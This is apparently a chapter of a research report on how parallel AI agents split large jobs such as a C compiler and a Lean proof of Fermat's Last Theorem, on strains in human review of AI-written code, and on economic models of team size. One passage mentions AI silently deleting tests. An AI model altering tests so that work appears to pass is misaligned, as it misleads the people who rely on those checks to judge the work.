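Most of the controlled tests used tasks that one agent could at least attempt alone. In 2026, developers ran groups of copied agents for days on jobs that would have taken one agent far longer. Nobody ran a single agent on the same jobs for comparison, but the records show how developers kept the copies from interfering with each other and, in one case, what the wasted effort was spent on.

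### Sixteen agents and one compiler

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

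The team had no leader, and the agents didn't message each other. To claim a task, an agent added a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that tracked changes to the code, forced the second to pick another. After finishing a task, an agent fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts. Each new session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep progress notes in the project for the next agent.

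Running 16 agents in parallel worked while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was a single pass-or-fail test. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to get the agents working in parallel again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the fault lay outside that selection. If it failed, the test could be rerun with GCC compiling some of the selected files, which narrowed down the fault. Agents with different selections found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed a further method to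 find those.

The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 14 read for each one written. Some of that reading was agents learning their way around the project at the start of new sessions, though Carlini doesn't say how much. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so one of the standing jobs Carlini gave to some agents was merging duplicate code.

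The compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, but the programs it compiles run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are switched off. Near the end of development, new features often broke old ones. The compiler still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors.

### Where 30,000 agent runs went

The fullest figures on wasted effort come from Meta's *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.5 agents translated a 500-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean. The job took a week and about 30,000 agent runs, each with one assignment. Some agents wrote statements or proofs, others reviewed them, and a few looked for problems across the whole project. The estimated computing cost was roughly $100,000, depending on how much of the text the agents reread was billed at a discount.

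| What became of the run | Runs | Share of tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Its work joined the shared code | 3,490 | 20% |
| Reviewers approved its work, but it never joined | 589 | 2% |
| It used up its allowed revisions or turns | 987 | 8% |
| It submitted nothing because another task blocked it | 4,668 | 10% |
| It submitted nothing for other reasons | 14,192 | 9% |
| It was aborted | 6,120 | 52% |

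The project had 13,602 reviewer runs, and reviewers had no code to submit, so most of the 14,192 runs in the fifth row were not wasted. Among the other runs, about a fifth contributed to the shared code.

The aborted half is also hard to count as a coordination cost, because much of it came from timeouts and restarts early on, when the agents overloaded a shared file system. The blocked runs are a clearer example of a coordination cost. Agents often noted which tasks had to come first, but the system didn't use these notes and sent new agents to tasks that were still blocked.

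The worst congestion was in the merge queue, which added changes to the shared code one at a time. By the time an agent's work reached the front, the code had often changed and the agent had to revise it. Some agents gave up and filed a problem report. The system then launched more agents to handle the reports, and those agents' changes joined the same queue.

Agents working on three different chapters also wrote separate definitions of the same type of object. A later agent wrote a shared definition, and two chapters switched to it. The third had 8,000 lines built on its own definition, so the agents proved that definition equivalent to the shared one. For a harder concept, agents wrote two definitions that disagreed, and both were wrong. Agents proved what was true of the faulty definitions and left notes about the rest, but none of them traced the problem to its source.

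Gloeckle and colleagues think better organisation could cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 10 without a better model.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete version in Lean. Dozens of agents had written it over 11 days in August, using a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

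Earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they duplicated work. About 7% of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate, came from these attempts.

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia. Peng, who also works at Anthropic, directed the run. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that agents struggle when they all fill gaps in one set of files, because they interfere with each other's edits and their changes set off the kind of rechecking that slowed Axiom's run. The platform therefore stores each statement separately from its proof, and nobody can edit a statement once it is published.

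As in Turing Agent, an agent can split a statement into smaller ones by proving that together they imply it. Once the smaller ones have proofs, the platform marks the original as proved. The links between statements form a map of the project, which an agent can use to find unproved statements that are ready to work on. To avoid duplicates, agents search descriptions of existing statements before adding new ones.

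An agent could still waste days trying to prove something false, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone started on it. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case worked. Another reviewer calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma.

The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean. They proved some 30,300 theorems, and the final proof used about 29,500 of them, so very few of the published statements went unused. Duplication was much more common inside the proofs. According to the model's own assessment of its work in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated one in another file word for word, and about a fifth of the lines were copies. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files.

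This duplication resulted from keeping the agents apart. An agent with its own file couldn't break another agent's proof, but it also couldn't easily use the small helper results in other agents' files. Writing them again may well have been quicker than coordinating, but it made later maintenance harder. One upgrade of Lean and its library required changes to 26% of the proof files.

### A thousand agents and a database

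In November, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported a second run, in which 1,000 agents ran on an early version of that model. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) rounds to 30. They worked without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them.

One agent led, and the other 999 were helpers. The lead was instructed to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Every agent had Lean and its own branch of the code. They shared a general-purpose database, Postgres, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. Its transactions kept simultaneous changes from getting mixed up, so all 1,000 agents could write to it at once. The lead also received 19 automatic reminders of the time left, with encouragement to continue.

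More than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on a single machine had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The 1,000 agents each had their own virtual machine instead.

If 1,000 agents share a database, they need only one link each instead of a link for every pair. IBM tried something similar with the OS/360 workbook, but sent every change to every programmer. An agent can retrieve only the database entries that concern its task. It still depends on other agents to write down what they learn, and a shared system can become a bottleneck, as Meta's merge queue did.

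### What the two times can show

| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 264 hours | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Output tokens per hour | 23 million | 70 million |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Lines per hour | 49,000 | 65,000 |

The time fell by a factor of 9.2, or 8.8 with the rounded figure, while the number of agents rose by a factor of 20 if "dozens" means 50. The speedup was therefore less than half the increase in agents, but this is not a fair measure of each agent's effectiveness because the two teams wrote different amounts. The second proof was one-seventh as long, and the larger team wrote only about 1.3 times as many lines per hour. Measured in lines, most of the time saved came from writing a shorter proof, though in tokens it came about equally from writing less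 and writing faster.

Lines are a poor measure of work here because many of those in the first proof were copies or boilerplate. Tokens are a better measure, and by that count each agent in the second run wrote about a sixth as much per hour as each agent in the first, again assuming the first run had 50 agents. Helpers may have spent time waiting for the lead, for another agent's result or for Lean to check a proof. The newer model may also have needed fewer tokens to reach the same result, and output tokens alone can't distinguish this from waiting.

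The second team also had a head start. Its instructions included 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones), the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The first team had to work out its own milestones, although it had published proofs to follow and adapted 106 files from earlier Lean projects. A better model and this extra material would have made the second run faster with any number of agents. Working without Prove2Me and Peng's directions may have slowed it down. The 264 hours don't include the failed attempts before the first run.

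These two runs don show how large coordination costs are. Measuring them would require giving the same model the same material and tools and changing only the number of agents. The second run does show that 1,000 agents can finish a connected piece of work without obstructing each other so badly that it stalls, which is what happened when teams of 80 older models tried to build a game.

The output tokens would have cost about $300,000 in the first run and $80,000 in the second, at the list prices for the two generations of model given in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Input tokens cost extra. In Meta's project, output made up only about $14,000 of the estimated $100,000 cost, so either run could have cost several times more in total.

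A large number of agents isn't always necessary. Six agents on Prove2Me wrote 151,000 lines of Lean from another textbook in 13 days, using two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400. Meta's project produced 130,000 lines in seven days. Chen and colleagues caution that the books differed, the six agents used newer models, and subscription prices aren't comparable with Meta's costs.

### Why these jobs suited copies

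In all these projects, an agent could find out within minutes or hours whether its part worked, without asking a person or another agent. Lean checked the proofs, and test suites checked the compiler. Carlini warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

The jobs also had many parts. The first Fermat proof had 29,511 theorems, so dozens of agents rarely had to wait for something to do. The second team started with only 60 statements, about one for every 17 agents, and had to split them further before most of the agents could work.

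Both problems also had known solutions. The compiler team could check its compiler against GCC, and mathematicians had already worked out how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Copies working on an open problem would have fewer known results to guide them, and they might not know how to divide the work until they had nearly finished it.

### What the people in charge had to understand

Carlini directed the compiler project alone, apart from some help from colleagues, and spent most of the effort on tests and on the agents' working environment. That took a good understanding of how compilers fail and how the agents behaved, but it didn't require reading 100,000 lines of code. For example, Carlini found that the agents would spend hours running tests if allowed to, and gave them an option to run a small sample instead.

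Meta's researchers chose not to study the proofs. They paused the run a few times, asked other agents to report what was holding it up, and decided which problems to prioritize.

People wrote only one line of Lean for the first Fermat proof, the statement of the theorem. Peng guided the mathematics only with occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Making that remark requires knowing the subject, but not how the agents then built the Jacobian. Lean checked the proof, as it did for the classification.

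Prove2Me normally requires more of people. Whoever proposes a project must confirm that its goal, definitions and milestones are stated correctly. To help, an agent that hasn't seen the original text translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original. The person has the same number of statements to check however many lemmas the agents add.

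None of this produces people who can explain the proof. The model's assessment, which Anthropic published, calls its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem "not readable as mathematics". The released files have no comments because the agents had mixed mathematical notes with bookkeeping, and Anthropic removed both. Anthropic did publish a written guide to the proof. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, told Anthropic that the result was extraordinary and that others could build on it. But he also said that it tells us nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

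Buzzard's project at Imperial College London is slower partly because people review every change. It also moves general results into Mathlib, the main shared library for Lean. Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything AI writes for them, and by mid-2026 it already had more than 2,600 proposed changes open. The model suggested that people write new versions of the most useful parts for Mathlib, using the agents' files as a reference.

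## Software teams reviewing code written by AI

Lean checked the Fermat proofs, so nobody had to read them. Most software has no equivalent check, and companies still rely on programmers to read each other's code before merging it into a shared program. DX, which sells tools for measuring software teams, reports in *AI in engineering* that AI wrote more than half of merged code by the second quarter of 2026. Programmers can now produce more code by running more agents, but their colleagues still have to review it.

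### How a change gets into a shared program

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to its files. One or more colleagues read the changes, comment on particular lines and ask for revisions. Once they approve, the programmer can merge the changes into the version everyone works from. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists several purposes of review besides finding defects, including passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. A team's shared understanding of its program therefore depends partly on review.

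A reviewer has to understand more than the changed lines. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others there in the summer of 2026. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but broke something in how nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team noticed only after merging it. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to know what else depended on that code. Another interviewee said that AI often adds things the program doesn't need, and that the reviewer then has to ask whether the author wanted them.

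Larger changes tend to touch more parts of a program, so their reviewers need to know more of it. More frequent changes make everyone's knowledge go out of date faster. The number of possible conflicts between unmerged changes grows in the same way as the number of links between people, though most changes don't affect each other. One interviewee's team had several open changes that depended on one another, so nobody could tell what merging one of them would do.

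Reviewers used to save time by trusting their colleagues. One said they used to review a reliable programmer's code only lightly, but now have to check every change as closely as they would an intern's, because they can't tell how carefully the author looked at it.

With AI, one author can also submit far more code for review in a day. In OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent Codex, Epoch AI found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours, or three ordinary working days, without AI. These time estimates are rough because AI models made them.

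### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

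AI probably caused only part of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The table combines this growth with the review rates that He and colleagues found. It starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assumes that the rates cover the same months.

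| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The number of reviews with a written comment rose by two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

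Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received slightly more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. One possible reason is that reviewers needed more time to work out what the code did.

The measures showed no visible collapse in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests in general, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. These measures also miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

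The company was a favourable case because it had many new projects and did not limit what developers could spend on AI tools. When developers began using AI, their output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no change. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that AI more often misses the context it needs in old code, where old and new conventions are mixed.

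### Faster individuals and whole teams

The best-known randomised trial of AI coding tools, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured individuals. It found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but that result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). The true saving is probably larger, because 30 to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

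In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had roughly tripled their speed and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how much developers had overestimated their gains in the past. The trials and the survey both concern people's own work, so they would not count any extra hours colleagues spend reviewing it.

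Evidence on whole teams comes mostly from surveys. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports a Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. People who relied more on AI reported higher throughput (more changes reached users, and sooner) but also more instability (more releases needed urgent repair). A year earlier, higher AI use was associated with lower throughput, so teams may have learned to use the tools better. AI use had no measurable relationship with friction, the obstacles that slow people's work. DORA suggests that some effort may have moved from writing code to checking it, and that a larger volume of changes could raise coordination costs. The survey took place in June and July 2025, when 61% of respondents had never let an AI agent work largely unsupervised, so it can't show much about the agents teams use now.

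Companies that sell tools to software teams report similar problems, though they benefit when customers worry about them. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* describes data from the company's customers. Developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but delivery by their organisations stayed flat. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) gives further figures from the same data, which covered more than 10,000 developers. In teams that used AI heavily, review time rose by 91%, the average pull request grew by 154% and bugs rose by 9%.

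Powell and Schmitt (2026) report in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* that average throughput rose by 59% in data from CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing, with almost all of the gain in the top teams. In a survey by another vendor, Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

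Public projects on GitHub show less strain. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged somewhat sooner than people's, though most differences between the two were negligible. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies disagree even on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than people's. Many of these studies use the same dataset but select different agents and projects from it. Fast merging is also hard to interpret, since it can mean that a change was simple or that nobody read it closely.

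### Who can still explain the code

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers whether they had encountered various problems more or less often since their coworkers began using AI to write code. The table gives four of the answers. The remaining respondents saw no change.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
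| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked context the reviewer needed | 20% | 47% |

Written descriptions of code changes have improved, while authors have become less able to explain the changes themselves. An AI system can describe in detail what a change does, but when a reviewer asks why it was done that way, the author may never have known. One interviewee who asked was told only that the AI had done it and the author had left it like that. Before AI, at least one person on the team, the author, usually understood a change when it went in.

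The survey is less clear about whether the team as a whole understands less. Of those asked, 62% agreed that review felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. A senior developer who used to teach colleagues through review now felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs". But 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the program and 38% disagreed, a gap too small to show a decline.

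These are impressions from the 9% of developers who answered the invitation, and people struggling with review may have been more likely to reply. Only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-written code became common, so the survey can't show whether newcomers learn the program as well as their predecessors did. A more direct test would be to pick parts of a program, count how many team members could explain or repair each one, and repeat the count a year later. Neither Newman and colleagues nor He and colleagues did this.

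The earlier research that He and colleagues cite is mixed. Martin-Lopez and co-authors linked AI assistance to weaker understanding and ownership of code, and another study found that maintenance was falling to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Borg and co-authors, however, ran a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that other people had written with AI, and found no sign that it was harder to maintain. These results are compatible, because code can be clear enough for a newcomer to learn even if the team that merged it never learned it. That team has postponed the work of understanding the code, and can catch up only if it finds the time later.

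DORA found that using AI probably didn't make developers feel less ownership of their code. That is reassuring about motivation, but developers can feel ownership of code they can't explain.

### More reviewers, or fewer people who each own more

Assigning more people to review code can preserve human understanding, but it requires more coordination. About 31% of the developers Newman and colleagues asked had seen teams assign more people or hours, but only 11% named this among the two most helpful measures. The company He and colleagues studied would have needed almost three times as many reviewers as in early 2025 to keep the share of pull requests with a human comment at 39%, assuming reviewers commented at their April 2026 rate. As in Brooks's law, training the new reviewers would also take time from people who are already busy reviewing.

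A company could instead use smaller teams in which each person owns a larger part of the program. The model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) would favour this when agents improve. Smaller teams would have fewer boundaries between owners, where mistakes easily go unnoticed. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight AI agents shared an eight-step calculation and failed in all ten runs. In every run, the agents discussed whether to round at each step or only at the end, but they never agreed, and no agent was responsible for deciding.

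Wider ownership reduces coordination without reducing understanding only if owners learn all the code they own. Developers under pressure seem to be taking on less instead, as about 30% of those asked had narrowed the range of code they review, and they rated this among the more helpful ways to manage their attention. AI also makes it easier to change code without understanding it. One interviewee thought subtle errors were more likely when the author was a junior engineer or came from another team.

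Modular work reduces the need for anyone to know the whole. In the foreword to DORA's survey, Gene Kim describes an AI pilot at Adidas in which teams that could release their work independently gained 20 to 30% in productivity, while teams whose work was closely tied to a central business system gained little or nothing. This is one company's account of its own pilot, but it fits the pattern that AI speeds up delivery most where people have the least to integrate. Modular work also means that each team knows less about how the other teams' parts work inside, as in Parnas's scheme for software.

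### Letting machines do some of the checking

Automatic tests run the program after each change and compare the results with the expected ones. Google Cloud (2025) warns that without strong testing and fast feedback, a larger volume of changes leads to instability. After the number of merged code changes at Spotify more than doubled, the company revised its testing, its monitoring and its means of undoing faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

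Tests reduce the work of integration because a reviewer doesn't need to trace every effect that a test covers. Unlike Lean, they can miss any fault that nobody thought to test for, and Kim mentions AI silently deleting tests. Writing a good test also requires someone to understand what the program should do. Someone who sees only that the tests passed learns that the change probably works, but not how it works.

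AI reviewers read the code and comment on it as a colleague would. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with heavy loads are more likely to turn to AI. More than half said that AI comments missed important problems at least half the time. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that greater use of AI agents in review was associated with shorter delays in projects that had adopted AI gradually or had taken up agents quickly. But AI-assisted review was associated with longer delays in projects that had rushed to adopt the earlier language models.

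Replacing a human reviewer with an AI saves the team time, but one fewer person reads the code. This loss is smaller if people spend the saved time on questions they understand better than the AI does. Most developers (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, which may matter more for shared understanding than the details of each line. Some companies have gone much further, such as StrongDM, a software company that tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

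The measure that the most developers found helpful was having authors review their own changes before asking a colleague to do so. This reduces the load on reviewers, and if authors read the code themselves, at least one person will understand it. But the survey also counted authors who ran an AI check instead of reading the code, which would remove some errors without helping anyone understand the code. Almost as many developers chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. This saves reviewers from working out the reasons for a change and leaves a record for whoever has to repair it later.

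Among developers who used AI for review, 79% used it to understand a change or to guide their reading. Some asked it to show how the parts of a large change depended on each other, which can help a person read the code in a sensible order. Others read the AI's explanation instead of the code. One engineering manager said that most changes were becoming more of a "black box" because AI was translating them. The manager was still looking for a way to follow both the overall picture and the details.

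A summary lets one person track more changes, but they can't check the code from it, much as physicists at CERN couldn't check a result from a summary of summaries. After relying on AI, almost half of the respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Newman and colleagues collected strategies that developers found helpful for the other main problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

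## Models of how many experts are worth adding

A software company that can't keep up with its reviews can hire more reviewers, but each newcomer makes the group harder to coordinate. Economists and computer scientists have written formulas for this trade-off. Hardly anyone has measured their inputs, so the formulas are more useful for predicting whether the best team size rises or falls than for calculating it. Researchers can also use them to work out what would happen if AI output grew a hundredfold while people read no faster.

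### Specialising until it stops paying

Becker and Murphy describe a team whose product requires many different tasks. The n members share the tasks equally, and each divides their time between learning their tasks and doing them. In a larger team each member has fewer tasks, so they can spend longer learning each one and use that skill for more hours. Becker and Murphy write output per person as An^θ, where A stands for the technology and general knowledge available, and θ is larger when time spent learning raises productivity more.

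Each person also bears a coordination cost of λn^β. This covers shirking, members who hold out for a bigger share of the proceeds, and breakdowns that happen when specialists give each other misleading information. Net output per person is therefore

y = An^θ − λn^β.

Becker and Murphy assume that β is larger than θ, so costs eventually outgrow gains. The best team size is the point at which one more member would raise the cost per person by as much as the gain:

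n* = (θA/(λβ))^(1/(β−θ)).

Suppose A = 10, θ = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and β = 1. With β = 1, each person's loss to coordination grows in proportion to team size, as it would if everyone had to talk to everyone. The best team then has 2,500 people, each of whom produces 500 and loses 250 of it to coordination.

If better tools halve λ, the best team grows to 10,000, and each person produces 1,000 and loses 500 to coordination. That loss is twice what it was before, because the team has quadrupled while λ has only halved. A team that adopts a better way of communicating may therefore spend the same share of its effort on coordination and still be better off.

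The size of the best team depends heavily on β. With the other numbers unchanged, the best team has 33 people if β is 1.5 and almost 20 million if β is 0.75. Becker and Murphy don't estimate β or θ, so a research institute can't use their formula to decide how many people to hire.

Becker and Murphy support their model with examples. Adam Smith had argued that the size of the market limits how far people specialise, and used a pin factory to illustrate the benefits of specialisation. Becker and Murphy ask why England's several pin factories didn't merge and divide the work more finely. They also point out that a large city has many paediatricians with the same skills, who could each have specialised in one childhood disease. But parents often don't know what is wrong with a child, so they would have to visit several such specialists. Becker and Murphy acknowledge other possible explanations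 for the separate factories, which may have made pins of different quality or sold them in separate local markets.

In the model, the best team size also grows with general knowledge, A. Doubling A in the example raises the best size from 2,500 to 10,000, with each member covering a quarter as many tasks. This seems to favour adding specialists as AI systems discover more, but only if people learn what the systems discover, because A includes only knowledge that workers have already learned. A new proof, for example, wouldn't raise A until people had done the work of understanding it.

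Becker and Murphy's best team size maximizes output per person, which is a sensible goal for firms that compete for workers. People trying to keep up with AI might care more about total output. In the example, total output rises until the team has 5,625 members, after which each new member reduces the others' output by more than they add. Even below that size, splitting the team can raise total output. Two teams of 2,500 produce 21% more than one team of 5,000. Splitting works for pins because each factory can make them independently. It is less suitable for shared understanding, because somebody would still have to reconcile what the two teams had learned.

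### Sending only the hard problems upward

The formula treats all members alike, but many organisations give their most knowledgeable people different work. In the economist Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, finding out who can solve a given problem takes effort. So most workers learn to solve common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialised problem solvers, who pass the hardest ones further up. This saves the experts' time for the problems that need them, and nobody has to learn everything.

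Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 results a week and one person can deal with ten. A hundred people at the bottom of a hierarchy settle 90% of the results and pass 100 upward. Ten people at the next level settle 90 of those, and one person at the top handles the last ten, for a total of 111 people. If output rises to 100,000 results a week and each level below the top still settles 90% of what reaches it, the hierarchy needs 11,111 people in five levels. An easy result takes no longer to settle than before, but the number of people has grown about a hundredfold, in line with output.

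In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Thomas Hubbard apply the theory to American lawyers and estimate that working in hierarchies raises the industry's output by at least 30%. They fitted a model to data on lawyers' earnings and how they organise their work, so the estimate depends on the theory being roughly right. Legal work also suits the theory well, since a partner can usually advise on one client's case without knowing about every other client's.

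In Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's (2006) version of the model, presented in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, hierarchies make differences in knowledge larger than they would be if everyone worked alone, and less skilled workers learn relatively less. Someone who can always ask an expert has less reason to study hard problems. This arrangement solves problems efficiently, but an organisation that needs new experts has to train them some other way.

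The theory also covers only the part of integration that deals with problems too hard for the person who first sees them. It doesn't cover contradictions between results that are each easy to understand. If two readers each check one such result and find nothing wrong, neither has a reason to pass anything upward, and nobody will notice the conflict unless someone looks at both results together.

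### Liang's model of teams with AI agents

Becker and Murphy's article dates from 1992, long before AI agents were available. Liang starts with one person who directs agents. That person tells the agents what to do, checks the results, corrects mistakes and divides the job into suitable pieces. Liang assumes that each of these tasks takes a constant average effort per decision, so a job with twice as many decisions takes twice the human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but the total effort still grows with the size of the job.

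In one of Liang's examples, telling the agents about a decision takes one unit of human effort and checking it takes 0.05. If the agents can correctly guess 99% of what the person wants, the average human effort is 0.06 units per decision, and five-sixths of that is checking.

For a team, Liang gives the time needed to finish a job as

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn.

E is the size of the job and c is the human effort required per unit, so the n members share cE units of work. Each also spends β per member on keeping everyone's intentions consistent. (This β is a cost, unlike the exponent in Becker and Murphy's formula.) The last term is the time spent integrating other people's output. It grows with τ, which measures how many times faster each person produces output with agents than without. The fastest team has

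n* = √(cE/(β + γτ))

members and takes 2√(cE(β + γτ)). Liang works out four cases for a job of size 5,000.

| Agents | Human effort per unit, c | Coordination and integration cost, β + γτ | Best team | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Twice the output | 0.5 | 0.7 | 59.8 | 83.7 |
| Five times the output | 0.2 | 1 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| Ten times the output | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18.3 | 54.8 |

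Liang concludes that AI agents make large teams less efficient because each person's output gives everyone else more to integrate. The arithmetic is correct, but the extra integration work explains less of the change than the drop in human work does. The best team size shrinks by a factor of 5.5 between the first row and the last. A factor of 3.2 comes from having only a tenth as much human work to share, and a factor of 1.7 comes from the extra integration work. The 1.7 is slightly too high because Liang sets γ to zero in the first row, as if people without agents never had to integrate each other's work. Using the same γ in every row would lower it to 1.6.

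Liang also says that five engineers with the best agents can match fifty without any. The formula gives 107.5 units of time for the five and 125 for the fifty, which is consistent with this claim. But this result assumes that agents cut human effort by 90%, and a company whose agents saved less would get a different answer.

Liang's simulations can't show whether the model's assumptions are right. The program draws the decisions in a job at random and adds a fixed amount of human effort for each kind of event, such as an error that a person must correct. Human effort then necessarily rises in proportion to the size of the job, because every decision takes the same effort on average. Liang acknowledges that the simulations do not "prove" the model. The figures for teams come from putting chosen values into the formula, not from simulations. Testing the assumptions would mean giving teams of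 different sizes the same job and the same agents, then repeating the comparison with better agents.

In Becker and Murphy's model, the best team size rises as knowledge grows, while in Liang's it falls as agents improve. They differ mainly because people in the first model specialise to master more knowledge, whereas in the second, agents take over most of the work on a job of fixed size. Liang's formula also leaves out any gain from specialising, so a person who handles a tenth of the job is no better at that part than someone who handles all of it. The formula fits a company that wants a finished program better than a field that needs people who can explain a growing number of results.

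### If output grows and people read no faster

Liang's table keeps the job at 5,000 while the agents improve. Specialists trying to understand AI output may instead face a growing amount of it, with each piece taking as long to understand as before. The same formula can describe this if E is the number of hours one person working alone would need to understand a batch of output. This example sets c to 1 and has each member spend half an hour per member on coordination, as in Liang's first row. The numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them mean much.

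For a batch that takes 5,000 hours to read, the fastest team has 100 people and takes 100 hours, with each person reading for 50 hours and coordinating for 50. If output rises a hundredfold, the fastest team has 1,000 people and takes 1,000 hours, so understanding the batch takes ten times as long even with ten times as many experts.

Adding even more people would lengthen the delay. Suppose a new batch arrives every 100 hours, and the team must finish each one before the next arrives. A team of 100 could understand 5,000 hours' worth of material in that time. A team of 150 would need 75 hours for coordination and could read only 3,750 hours' worth in the remaining 25. A team of 200 would have no time left to read. No team organised this way can handle more than 5,000 hours' worth in 100 hours, however many experts are available.

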